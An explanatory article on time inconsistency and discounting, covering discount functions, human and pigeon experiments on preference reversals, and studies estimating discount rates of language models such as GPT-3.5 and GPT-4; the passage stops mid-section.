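# Time-inconsistent preferences in language model agents

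## What time inconsistency is and how it is tested

An agent is time-inconsistent if it prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information to explain the change. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an everyday example. Almost anyone choosing on February 1 between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15 will pick the seven hours. Given the same choice on April 1, most people put the work off.

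Economists have studied such switches since the 1950s, largely to understand saving, debt and procrastination. The question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers increasingly run them as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal and see the results as they go. In a task with many steps, an agent's early plans are useful only if it later carries them out. Suppose a coding agent plans at step 5 to run every test before it finishes, but finishes at step 200 without running them. It may have learned something that made the tests pointless, or it may have lost track of the plan. The lapse counts as time inconsistency only if the agent skipped the tests because it now puts more weight on finishing soon than it did at step 5.

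The word "prefer" implies little about psychology here. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, treats a person's preferences as whatever ranking fits their choices, and remarks that many different thought processes could produce the same ranking. This definition also suits a language model agent, which prefers an option if it reliably picks that option.

### Discount functions

A discount function gives the weight a chooser puts on a reward at each delay. The discount rate is how fast that weight falls as the delay grows, and it needs a unit of time because 5% per day is much steeper than 5% per year. An option's value is its reward multiplied by the weight for its delay, and the chooser takes the option with the higher value. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) sets up this rule for a language model and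 treats the shape of the discount function as an open question.

Most of the research uses one of three functions. With *d* for the delay, they are:

- Exponential: e^(−rd). The rate r is the same at every delay. Writing δ for e^(−r) gives the equivalent form δ^d, which computer scientists usually call geometric discounting.
- Hyperbolic: 1/(1+kd). Here the rate at delay *d* is k/(1+kd), a formula set out in *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), so it falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.05 per day, the rate starts at 5% per day and is down to 2% per day for a reward a month away.
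- β–δ, or quasi-hyperbolic: a weight of 1 on anything immediate and βδ^d on everything later, with β below 1. The factor β is the present bias. It makes one sharp cut between now and later, and past that cut the function is exponential.

Now take a choice between $100 after *d* days and $120 after *d* + 7 days, and a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 per day. At *d* = 0 the $100 is worth its full 100, while the $120 is worth 120/1.35, or 88.9. The sooner reward wins. Push both payments back by 30 days and the values become 100/2.5 = 40 and 120/2.85 = 42.1, so the later reward wins. The values cross at *d* = 15. If this chooser always measures delay from the current day, it will plan a month ahead to hold out for the $120, keep to the plan for two weeks or so, and then go over to the $100. Such a switch, from the larger later reward to the smaller sooner one as both draw near, is a preference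 reversal. (Psychologists use the same term for a puzzle about choices between gambles, which is a different matter.)

The table sets this chooser beside three others. Each cell gives the value of the $100 first and the value of the $120 second.

| Chooser | *d* = 0 | *d* = 15 | *d* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per day | 100 / 88.9 | 57.1 / 57.1 | 40 / 42.1 |
| Exponential, r = 5% per day | 100 / 84.6 | 47.2 / 39.9 | 22.3 / 18.9 |
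| Exponential, r = 1% per day | 100 / 111.9 | 86.1 / 96.3 | 74.1 / 82.9 |
| β–δ, β = 0.8, δ = 1 | 100 / 96 | 80 / 96 | 80 / 96 |

Neither exponential chooser switches, and no exponential chooser could, because the ratio of the later reward's value to the sooner one's is 1.2 × e^(−7r), which does not depend on *d*. An exponential chooser prefers the $100 at every distance if r is above about 2.6% per day, and the $120 if r is below that.

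Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far off it is, an agent's plans stay consistent over time only if the agent discounts at a constant rate, that is, exponentially. Consistency requires that the relative weight of any two future dates stay the same as they approach. For example, 1957 has to count for as much against 1958 when 1957 arrives as it did in 1956. A constant rate ensures this because the passage of time then multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor. The proof does not show that a rational agent must discount exponentially. Economists adopted exponential discounting because it was easy to work with, according to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

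Impatience is different from time inconsistency. An agent that discounts exponentially at 5% per day is extremely impatient, since it refuses to wait a week for a 20% gain. But it is consistent, because it makes the same choice whether the week starts today or at any later date. Finding a high discount rate in a language model therefore does not show whether the model would stick to a plan.

The lack of a switch on one pair of rewards also does not prove consistency. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.01 per day takes the $120 at every distance, so it looks as consistent as an exponential one. If the $120 is replaced with $101, it takes $100 today, because the $101 is worth only about $94.40 to it now, but it prefers the $101 once the $100 is more than 600 days off. Careful experimenters therefore vary the amounts to find where the chooser switches. The earliest date offered also matters, because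 the β–δ chooser in the table switches only when the $100 becomes immediate. A questionnaire whose earliest payment is "tomorrow" would detect the hyperbolic chooser's inconsistency but miss the β–δ chooser's.

### One-sitting tests and follow-up tests

The easier way to look for a reversal is a one-sitting test, in which the experimenter asks two questions in the same session. The first is whether someone would take $100 today or $120 in a week, and the second is whether they would take $100 in 30 days or $120 in 37 days. In a follow-up test, the experimenter asks the second question now, waits 30 days, and offers the choice again when the $100 is due. Only the follow-up test can show whether someone has changed their mind.

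A chooser who answers "$100 today" and "$120 in 37 days" in one sitting has not, strictly, contradicted anything, because the two answers concern different dates. They foretell a change of mind only if the chooser will weigh delays in 30 days' time exactly as it weighs them now. Halevy makes this precise with three properties:

- Stationarity: at a single moment of choice, pushing both rewards back by the same amount leaves the ranking as it was.
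- Time invariance: the chooser ranks "$100 now or $120 in a week" the same way whatever day it is.
- Time consistency: the chooser ranks "$100 on June 1 or $120 on June 8" the same way whatever day it is.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, suppose someone satisfies stationarity and time invariance and compares the June payments at the beginning of May. By stationarity, they rank the payments as they would rank $100 now against $120 in a week. By time invariance, they will rank $100 now against $120 in a week the same way on June 1. On that date, these are the June payments, so their ranking has not changed. A reversal in one sitting breaks stationarity, so it proves time inconsistency only if time invariance holds.

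The inference can fail in both directions. Halevy describes a subject who doubts that the experimenter will pay later and so takes the money today, but who reasons that if the payments are still on offer in four weeks, waiting one more week will add little risk. Four weeks later, the experimenter is still there and the subject waits, as planned. Calendar dates can produce the same pattern. Strotz imagines someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday. The extra value is attached to the date and does not grow as the date approaches. Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example about wine on day 10 and concludes that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, whereas time consistency has some.

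In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove this as a theorem about artificial agents that act in steps. They let the discount function change as the agent ages, and show that the agent keeps to its plans if and only if, at every later step, the weights it gives to the remaining steps are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those same steps at the start. A fixed lifetime meets this condition. The agent counts every reward before step *m* in full and ignores the rest. Its horizon, measured from the present, shrinks with each step, so its discounting is neither stationary nor time-invariant, but the agent never changes its plan.

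The one-sitting test can also miss inconsistency, and these errors are harder to spot. A person may answer both questions patiently in the first session, passing the test, and still take the $100 when it comes due. In Halevy's main experiment, 18 of the 117 students, or about 15%, showed no reversal in the first session on the $100 choices but leaned more towards the immediate payment four weeks later. Some of them may have shifted because they ran short of cash between sessions. Whether such a shift is inconsistent or a sensible response to events depends on what the student could have foreseen, and a follow-up test cannot clearly establish that.

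Time invariance holds almost automatically for a language model across fresh sessions, but it is doubtful within a long task. A model asked the same question in a new session a month later will give the same distribution of answers unless the developer has updated it. An agent at step 200 of a task is the same model it was at step 1, but its context now includes 200 steps of actions and results, so it may weigh delays differently. A preference reversal between two standalone prompts is therefore weak evidence about an agent in the middle of a long task.

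In a follow-up test, subjects can look consistent by copying their earlier answers. Halevy withheld the first session's answers from subjects in the second session, partly to prevent this. An agent's transcript normally contains its earlier choice, so the agent can copy it. Deleting that choice prevents copying but also removes the plan that the test was meant to examine.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

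An agent's discount function is not enough to predict what it will do. An agent can "use" hyperbolic discounting in several ways, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) puts it, and they call for different models. Its behaviour depends largely on whether it foresees its own change of preference, a distinction Strotz made in 1955. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who don't foresee the change naive and those who do sophisticated. Naive people keep making plans and dropping them, behaviour Strotz called "spendthrift". Sophisticated people can either use a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises an option later, or settle for the best plan that they will actually follow.

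Their example is a report that someone must write on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive and sophisticated people give future losses half weight (β = 1/2, δ = 1). On the first Saturday, the naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. They delay again on the second Saturday, when the comparison is 5 against 4, and on the third, when it is 8 against 6.5, so they miss the best film. The sophisticated person works backwards. They know they would delay on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second would mean missing the film worth 13. On the second Saturday that loss counts as 6.5, which is worse than losing 5, so they would write the report then. Knowing this,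 they put it off on the first Saturday.

Foresight does not always help. Suppose the person instead has a ticket for only one of the four films. A naive person plans to wait for the fourth film but gives in during week three and sees the film worth 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in during week three, and therefore also in week two, so they see the worst film straight away.

Lattimore and Hutter's version uses an artificial agent that gives equal weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and ignores all later ones. At each step it can take a payout or continue, and the payout is 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three, and so on. At step one it plans to collect 2/3 at step two. At step two it also considers the 3/4 available at step three, so it continues. It repeats this forever and earns nothing, even though it has no particular bias towards the present.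 A sophisticated agent with the same short horizon can do much better by treating its future selves as other players in a game. If it expects the agent at step three to continue, it takes the payout at step two.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that the loss from changing plans is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the discount weights over the agent's run, so a rounding error does little harm. But the sum has a term for every step, and they construct a case in which the loss grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. Small inconsistencies could therefore matter more in long tasks than in short ones.

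### What "later" means for an agent

When a language model is offered a delayed reward, the delay may be only a date or length of time named in the prompt, whereas a person would have to live through it. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues ask a model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, but the session ends after the model answers, and it never receives either sum. Researchers can use such questions to estimate a discount function, but the questions alone don't include a later decision in which the model could reverse an earlier one.

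The delayed reward can also come at a later step of the agent's own task. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung let agents choose at every step between taking one point now and waiting for two at the end. Because language models have no inherent concept of time, they tell the agents at each step that another minute has passed.

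There is good reason to tell a model how much time has passed. A model runs no computation between messages, and Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that it cannot observe how long a user spent writing the next one. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that agents often failed to account for the real time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool again or rely on the information they already had.

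Access to a clock helps some agents far more than others. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods of between about a minute and 60 hours, with access to a clock throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time. Its running time hardly depended on the request. When the request on a given task was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, and it mostly stopped when it judged the task done. An experimenter who measured "later" in hours could easily mistake these early stops for a change of preference part-way through the task. Counting steps is safer because each one leaves a record of what the agent intended and what it then did.

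## What experiments on people have found

Researchers usually compare a language model's choices about delay with people's, but some of the first evidence for hyperbolic discounting came from pigeons. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry birds a choice of two keys. One key gave 2 seconds of access to food after *D* seconds, and the other gave 4 seconds after *D* + 4 seconds. When *D* was almost zero, all six birds preferred the smaller, sooner meal. When *D* was 8 seconds or more, they chose the larger one on most or all trials, whereas an exponential discounter would not have switched. When the experimenters brought *D* back to almost zero, four birds returned to the smaller meal and two kept choosing the larger.

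Each bird in this experiment pecked once per trial, so it could not abandon an earlier choice. Ainslie had come closer to testing that in *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974). Most of those birds took a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, which the birds could peck earlier in the trial to prevent the small reward from being offered. Three of the ten learned to use this key as a commitment device, and they ignored it when pecking it did not prevent the offer.

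Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, calls the connection between pigeons' choices and people's "rather tenuous", since an animal probably does not understand its choice as a person would. The case for hyperbolic discounting in people therefore has to rest on experiments with people, most of which have been about money.

### Questions about money

In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, Thaler (1981) offered people a hypothetical choice between a $15 prize today and a larger prize later, and asked how large the later prize would have to be to make waiting equally attractive. The median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. Collins calculates in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that these answers imply discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63% per year. When Thaler asked about one month, one year and ten years instead,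 the median answers were $20, $50 and $100, and the implied rate fell from 345% per year for the one-month wait to 19% for the ten-year wait.

This fall is steeper than the standard hyperbola allows. If the weight is 1/(1+*kd*), *k* is 4 per year for the three-month answer but only about 1.9 for the three-year answer.

All of Thaler's delays began on the day of the question, so his results could also mean that people discount less per month over a long interval than a short one, whenever it starts. Ruling this out requires keeping the interval fixed and changing when it starts, as Keren and Roelofsma did in 1995 with two rewards four weeks apart. When the smaller reward was available immediately, 82% of people chose it, compared with 37% of a separate group when it was 26 weeks away. The effect shrank greatly when both rewards were made uncertain, according to *Intertemporal preference reversals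 are associated with early activation of insula*, which suggests that part of the appeal of immediate money is its certainty.

The money questionnaire that psychologists use most often measures only how steeply people discount delayed rewards. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, offered 56 heroin patients and 60 people of similar age a series of choices between a smaller reward immediately ($11 to $80) and a larger one ($25 to $85) after a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they had chosen on a randomly selected question. The average discount rate, *k*, was about 0.025 per day for the patients and 0.013 for the controls. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $57 now to a typical patient and $72 to a typical control. MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues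 (2011), in *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, collected 64 comparisons of this kind, covering 56,013 people.

The score is an estimate of *k* based on a person's choices. One of the 27 questions offers $25 now or $60 in 14 days, and someone who finds these equally attractive has a *k* of (60/25 − 1)/14, or 0.1 per day. Someone who takes the $25 must have a higher *k*, and someone who waits must have a lower one. The answers to all 27 questions narrow *k* to a range, and the score is the geometric midpoint of that range. In *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, which used the questionnaire with college students, the possible scores ran from 0.00016 to 0.25.

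This procedure assumes a hyperbola, and the smaller reward is immediate in every question, so a score measures impatience but can't reveal a reversal.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about imaginary sums. The first choice was between about 10% of a typical month's household income now and 110% of that amount in a year. In the United States this was $500 or $550. If someone took the $500, the later offer rose to $600 and then to $750. If they waited, it fell to $510 and then to $505. Later questions tested for five departures from simple discounting:

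- Present bias, as the study uses the term: taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one.
- The magnitude effect: discounting large sums less steeply than small ones.
- Gain–loss asymmetry: discounting gains more steeply than payments.
- Delay–speedup asymmetry: giving different answers depending on whether the question describes a bonus for waiting or a charge for receiving the money early.
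- Subadditivity: discounting more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together.

At least one of these five patterns appeared in 54% of participants. Subadditivity was the least common, at 10.7%, followed by the magnitude effect at 13.8%, and gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40.1%. Most people therefore did not show present bias, although a test on a single pair of rewards can miss someone who discounts hyperbolically.

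Countries differed less than individuals did. On a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient), the average was 7.1 in Japan and 14.1 in Argentina, but nationality explained at most 20% of the variation in scores. High inflation was associated with steeper discounting but less present bias. Present bias may have been lower because someone who always takes the earlier payment never reverses a choice. The sample was not representative. Most participants found the survey through online discussions or personal contacts, and the researchers excluded almost half of the original 25,877 responses, mostly because people had failed an attention check, answered too fast or not finished.

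Using imaginary money seems to be a smaller problem. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) cites two meta-analyses. One found that hypothetical rewards made no difference to estimates of impatience, and the other found that they made no difference to estimates of present bias. This helps comparisons with language models, which usually answer hypothetical questions too. Cheung still advises economists to pay participants where possible, because the debate is not settled.

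Cheung also warns that people may prefer a smaller, sooner reward for reasons that have little to do with delay. Someone might choose one apple today over two tomorrow partly because they don't much want a second apple. An experimenter who assumes that two apples are worth twice as much as one will overestimate that person's impatience.

### Why work gives different results

Even with real money, the results of these experiments are hard to interpret, because people don't have to spend the money when they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient they are to spend. Using work instead of money avoids this problem, because people bear the effort when they do the work.

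*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared present bias for work and for money. Participants divided tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. They made one division in advance and another when the first date arrived, and either could be the one they had to carry out. They gave the first date about 9% more work when they decided in advance than when they decided on the day. The estimated present bias factor β was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money, where 1 means no bias. When offered a free commitment device that made their advance choice much more likely to count, 59% of participants accepted, and they tended to be more present-biased than those who declined.

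Halevy doubts that the difference comes from the type of reward. Participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory but their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date. The two decisions also had unequal chances of being carried out, which alone might have affected the answers. Augenblick and colleagues made the chances equal in a replication, but the shift in work was then significant only at high interest rates, where each postponed task added more work later.

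*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles. In each experiment, people divided a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. The average β was between about 0.95 and 0.97, so people were slightly present-biased on average. The estimates varied widely, and the type of reward explained more of this variation than any other factor. Bias was stronger for rewards other than money, but this contrast weakened after a correction for researchers' tendency to report the results they expected.

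People probably have a moderate present bias for work and a weak one for money. The work experiments are also more relevant to language model agents, whose long tasks consist of steps to carry out. However, people put off transcription because it is tedious, and an agent may have no equivalent reason to delay.

### Asking again when the date arrives

*Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) reports two follow-up tests. In the first, 128 people made choices between two sums, such as £21 and £22, on four successive Tuesdays, with the larger arriving a week after the smaller. Each week the researchers paid one person in fifteen for one of their choices.

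In the first week the group showed the pattern usually found when people make all their choices in one sitting, with 47% choosing the smaller sum when it was available within a day and 38% or 39% when it was further off. But this pattern did not predict how people chose as the later pairs drew near. For the last pair, 38% chose the smaller sum at the start and 39% chose it when it came due. Across all the pairs that people saw both in advance and on the day, 44 choices switched from patient to impatient and 42 switched the other way.

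The second experiment offered 201 people a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks or a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, they unexpectedly got to choose again, and the researchers could email the $20 certificates within an hour. Nineteen people switched from the $21 certificate to the $20 one, and 20 switched the other way.

Earlier follow-up tests had given conflicting results. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered patients in a substance abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25% more on Monday, and most of those who switched chose the earlier payment. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used a similar design with business students, and most of their switches were to the later payment. Read and colleagues suspect social pressure, because in both studies the participants knew each other and could discuss their choices. The patients had reason to want cash for the weekend, while the students may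 have pushed each other towards the more profitable option.

In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen found a much clearer effect with food. They asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again just before eating. Of the 75 people who changed their choice, 70 switched from fruit to junk food.

| Follow-up test | Choice | Switched to the impatient option | Switched to the patient option |
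|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money, three days apart | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money, one week apart | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates, two weeks apart | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy, main experiment | Money, one week apart | 37 | 24 |
| Halevy, second experiment | Money, one week apart | 22 | 12 |
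| Read and van Leeuwen | Fruit (patient) or junk food (impatient) | 70 | 5 |

Hyperbolic discounting could explain the snack result, but the experiment does not prove it. The explanation assumes that junk food gives its pleasure at once and fruit gives its benefits later, and the experiment measured neither. Seeing or smelling food can also make people want it, regardless of how they discount delayed rewards.

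The figures for Halevy measure a subtler kind of change. Students chose between $100 and a series of amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, which showed how much each of them needed to be paid to wait. A student counts as having switched if that amount rose or fell between the advance choice and the later one. More of those who switched became less patient than more patient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

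The same students also answered both questions in one sitting, so the results show how well the easier test predicts the harder one. In the main experiment, 51 students named different prices for immediate and distant payments in the first session, and 36 of them (71%) changed their price over time. So did 25 of the 66 who named the same price for both (38%). In the second experiment, the figures were 22 of 25 (88%) and 12 of 34 (35%). Some of these changes were only a dollar. If differences of up to a dollar don't count, the figures become 62% and 30% in the main experiment and 73% and 24% in the second.

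People who switch in one sitting are therefore about two or three times as likely to switch later. This makes a switch a useful warning sign, but many people who switch in one sitting later stick to their choices, and many others change their minds. Knowing that someone switched also tells us little about the direction of the switch. Of the 51 students in the main experiment, only 22 had the textbook pattern of greater impatience for immediate payments, while the other 29 were more impatient about distant ones.

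People also change their minds for ordinary reasons. One woman in the gift certificate experiment realised that her husband's birthday was approaching and took the $20 to put towards a present. Shortage of cash probably explains many of the switches Halevy observed. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every delayed payment at least once when they could have $100 immediately, and they included 18 of the 37 who became more impatient over time. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2015), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, conclude from a field experiment that where people are short of cash, neither a reversal within one sitting nor a change over time is enough on its own to identify hyperbolic discounting.

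### Other causes of a falling discount rate

People's discount rates often fall with delay when they answer all the questions in one sitting. The usual explanation is impulsiveness, but there are at least three others, and they lead to different predictions about whether people will change their minds.

#### An uncertain risk

A promised reward may never arrive. If the chance of losing it is a constant *r* per day, the chance that it survives for *t* days is e^(−rt), so a person who cares only about this risk will discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, asked what happens if the person does not know *r*. Suppose they think low risks are likelier than high ones, and describe their beliefs with an exponential distribution whose mean is *k*. This has density (1/k)e^(−r/k). The weight on a reward at delay *t* is then its average chance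 of survival:

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) · (1/k)e^(−r/k) dr = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−r(t + 1/k)) dr = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. The rate falls because a reward that lasts a long time was probably never at much risk. High values of *r* contribute to the average at short delays, but their terms are close to zero at long delays.

The person will nonetheless keep to their plans. With *k* = 0.05 per day, they plan to wait for $120 in 37 days rather than take $100 in 30, like the earlier hyperbolic chooser with the same *k*. If the offer is still open after 30 days, they have learned that the risk is probably low, and their average estimate of it falls from 0.05 to 0.05/(1 + 0.05 × 30), or 0.02 per day. The $120, now 7 days away, is worth 120/(1 + 0.02 × 7), or about $105, so they still prefer it to $100 now. The hyperbolic chooser switched to the $100 because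 they learned nothing from the wait.

Read and colleagues point out that this kind of risk produces reversals in one sitting but not over time, the pattern they found in their first experiment. The same risk could also explain why 15 students in Halevy's main experiment named different prices for immediate and distant payments but kept to their advance choices. But about half of them were more impatient about the distant payments. Halevy suggests this could reflect a growing risk of missing class as the term went on.

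#### A mixture of people

The same integral applies to a group of people. If each person discounts at their own constant rate, and those rates follow the same exponential distribution, the group's average discount weight is 1/(1+kt), which is hyperbolic even though no individual's discounting is. Weitzman used this in *Gamma Discounting* (2001), after asking 2,160 economists what discount rate society should use for long-term projects. Their answers averaged about 4% per year. Averaging the discount weights implied by those answers gave a rate of about 4% for the near future, falling towards zero over several centuries.

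Even two people choosing jointly can reverse their choice when neither person's own preference changes. Suppose one discounts at 1% per day and the other at 10%, and they choose by averaging their values. Between $100 now and $120 in a week, the averages are $100 and $85.70, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days later, the averages are $39.50 and $42.90, so they choose the $120. The more patient person always prefers the $120 and the other always prefers the $100, but after a month's discounting the impatient person's values are so small that they barely affect the average.

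Jackson and Yariv proved in 2014 that if a group's members have different discount rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless it lets one member decide. The proof assumes that the group combines preferences the same way on every date. The pair could keep to their plan if, on day 30, they gave each person's view the reduced weight it had when they made the plan.

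A mixture of exponential discounters can't explain all of these findings. If every person discounts exponentially, each makes the same choice at both distances, so the proportion choosing the smaller reward should not change, but Keren and Roelofsma saw it fall from 82% to 37%. Nor can a mixture explain Thaler's medians. If each person had a constant rate, the median answer at every delay would come from the person with the median rate, and the implied rate would stay the same. A mixture can still mislead researchers who average values or fit one curve to many people, and the same is true for answers pooled from several language models or from differently worded prompts.

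#### A difficult calculation

Working out what a delayed payment is worth is hard, and people may do it badly. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay. They asked people to value immediate payments that were first reduced by a fixed percentage a set number of times. This task uses the same arithmetic as exponential discounting and has a correct answer. People still produced the standard anomalies, including what looked like extreme short-term impatience and hyperbolic discounting. People who made larger errors on this task, and people who were less sure of their answers, also showed stronger anomalies in choices that did involve delay.

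Errors of this kind produce a hyperbolic pattern if people who are unsure give answers that are too close to the middle, because they then react too strongly to the existence of a delay and too weakly to its length. For example, someone might have a true discount rate of 1% per month but estimate the weight of any delayed reward as 30% closer to one half than it should be. For a delay of one month, the correct weight is 0.99 and they use 0.84, as if they discounted at 17% per month. For a delay of five years, the correct weight is 0.55 and they use 0.53, which implies a rate of about 1% per month.

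Rubinstein had earlier proposed that people use a simpler shortcut. When two dates seem similar, as 26 and 30 weeks do, people may ignore the difference and choose the larger amount. "Now" and "in four weeks" don't seem similar, so people take the delay into account.

Unlike uncertain risk, a calculation error can make someone change their mind. A month ahead, the person in the example would plan to wait the extra week for $110 rather than take $100. Once the $100 was available, they could value it without any calculation, but the $110 would seem worth only about $93, so they would take the $100. Their choices would be time-inconsistent even though they had no special desire for immediate rewards. Help with the arithmetic might be enough to stop them switching.

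## Money now or money later: discount rates from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers began asking language models economists' questions about money now or later in 2023. The models looked less patient than people in the first results, but more patient in some results from 2026. The studies differ in the models they test, the people they compare them with, and the units they use for discount rates. Converting the rates to one unit removes much of the contradiction.

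### The first estimates

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find out whether market researchers could use them in place of survey participants. The prompt told the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". Models sometimes refuse such questions on the grounds that they have no preferences, so the researchers began each conversation with a prewritten reply in which the model agreed to take part.

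Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum one to 36 months after that. The larger sum included interest for the extra wait, at one of seven rates from 5% to 200% per year. At 25%, for example, waiting another 24 months turned 1,000 tokens into 1,562. They asked the questions in 22 languages. Because GPT models tend to pick whichever option comes first, they put the sooner reward first half the time. They asked GPT-3.5 each question 100 times and GPT-4 ten times.

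GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. It was no more likely to wait three years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the choice depends on the date, and the amount matters only if the dates are the same. That is slightly too strong, since a model that ranked strictly by date would have chosen the sooner reward every time. But the length of the wait did affect GPT-3.5's choices, while the amount affected them only when both rewards arrived together.

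GPT-4 waited even less often, 16% of the time, but higher interest did make it more willing to wait. Goli and Singh could therefore estimate a discount rate for it. They assumed exponential discounting at a yearly rate δ, so that a reward *d* months away keeps a fraction 1/(1+δ)^(d/12) of its value. They also allowed for noise. If V_S and V_L are the discounted values of the sooner and later rewards, the model's odds of waiting are

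(V_L / V_S)^(1/μ)

where μ is the amount of noise. Suppose δ is 200% per year and the choice is between 1,000 tokens and 1,500 a year later. Seen from the earlier date, the 1,500 is worth 500, or half as much as the 1,000. With μ = 1, the odds of waiting are 1 to 2, so the model waits a third of the time. With μ = 0.5 the odds are 1 to 4, and it waits a fifth of the time. The estimates are the δ and μ that make the observed choices most probable.

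GPT-4's estimated discount rate was above 100% per year in every language. When the researchers offered US dollars in English instead of tokens, the estimate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in Shelley's earlier experiments with people. When they offered Danish kroner in Danish, it was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two studies that paid people in kroner.

The estimates for tokens were even higher, but they are less certain than they look. Across the languages, they clustered around 200% per year, which was also the highest interest rate offered. A chooser with that discount rate would be indifferent at the highest rate and lean towards the sooner reward at all the others. Because no offer was generous enough to make such a chooser clearly prefer waiting, the figure depends partly on the assumed formula.

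GPT-4 became more patient when prompted to think step by step and explain its decision. It then chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, and its estimated discount rate fell to about 120–150% per year.

The choice of language affected GPT-4's discount rate less than asking for an explanation did. Some languages, such as German and Mandarin, let speakers describe the future in the present tense. A German can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go tomorrow to the cinema". Earlier research had found that speakers of these languages save more and plan further ahead than speakers of languages such as English, which usually mark the future with a word like "will". GPT-4 likewise had a lower discount rate in the first group of languages, with a 95% confidence interval of 172–195% per year, compared with 195–221% in the second. With explanations, the intervals were 121–137% and 130–147%,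 which overlap. Judging by the midpoints, the language group changed the rate by 10 to 25 percentage points, and asking for an explanation changed it by 55 to 70.

Grammar may not explain the language effect. The first group includes Danish, Finnish, Japanese, Norwegian and Swedish, whose speakers mostly live in rich countries with long histories of low inflation, and people write differently about saving where money holds its value. The ranking of the languages by patience also changed considerably with the model and prompt style. If grammar and patience had a stable link, the ranking should have changed less.

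In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models to choose between an immediate payment and a later one, such as $920 now or $1,000 in a month. They varied the immediate sum from $0 to $1,000 and the delay from one month to 50 years, and asked about each of the 217 combinations 100 times. For each delay, they found the immediate sum at which the model switched from usually waiting to usually taking the immediate payment. They fitted the hyperbola 1/(1+kd) to those sums and compared *k* with a value from a 1991 experiment on people. Every model they analysed discounted more steeply than the people had.

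Both studies used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their designs complement each other. Goli and Singh put the sooner reward a month away to avoid present bias. GPT-4 appeared to discount more steeply than people in their experiment too, so a special attraction to immediate money can't fully explain its impatience.

### Models that no discount rate fits

Ross and colleagues' result covers only the three models, out of nine tested, that passed a competence test. To pass, a model had to value $1,000 less the longer the delay and prefer some money to none, however late it came. A model would fail, for instance, if it valued $1,000 in 20 years at $50 now but $1,000 in 50 years at $100 now.

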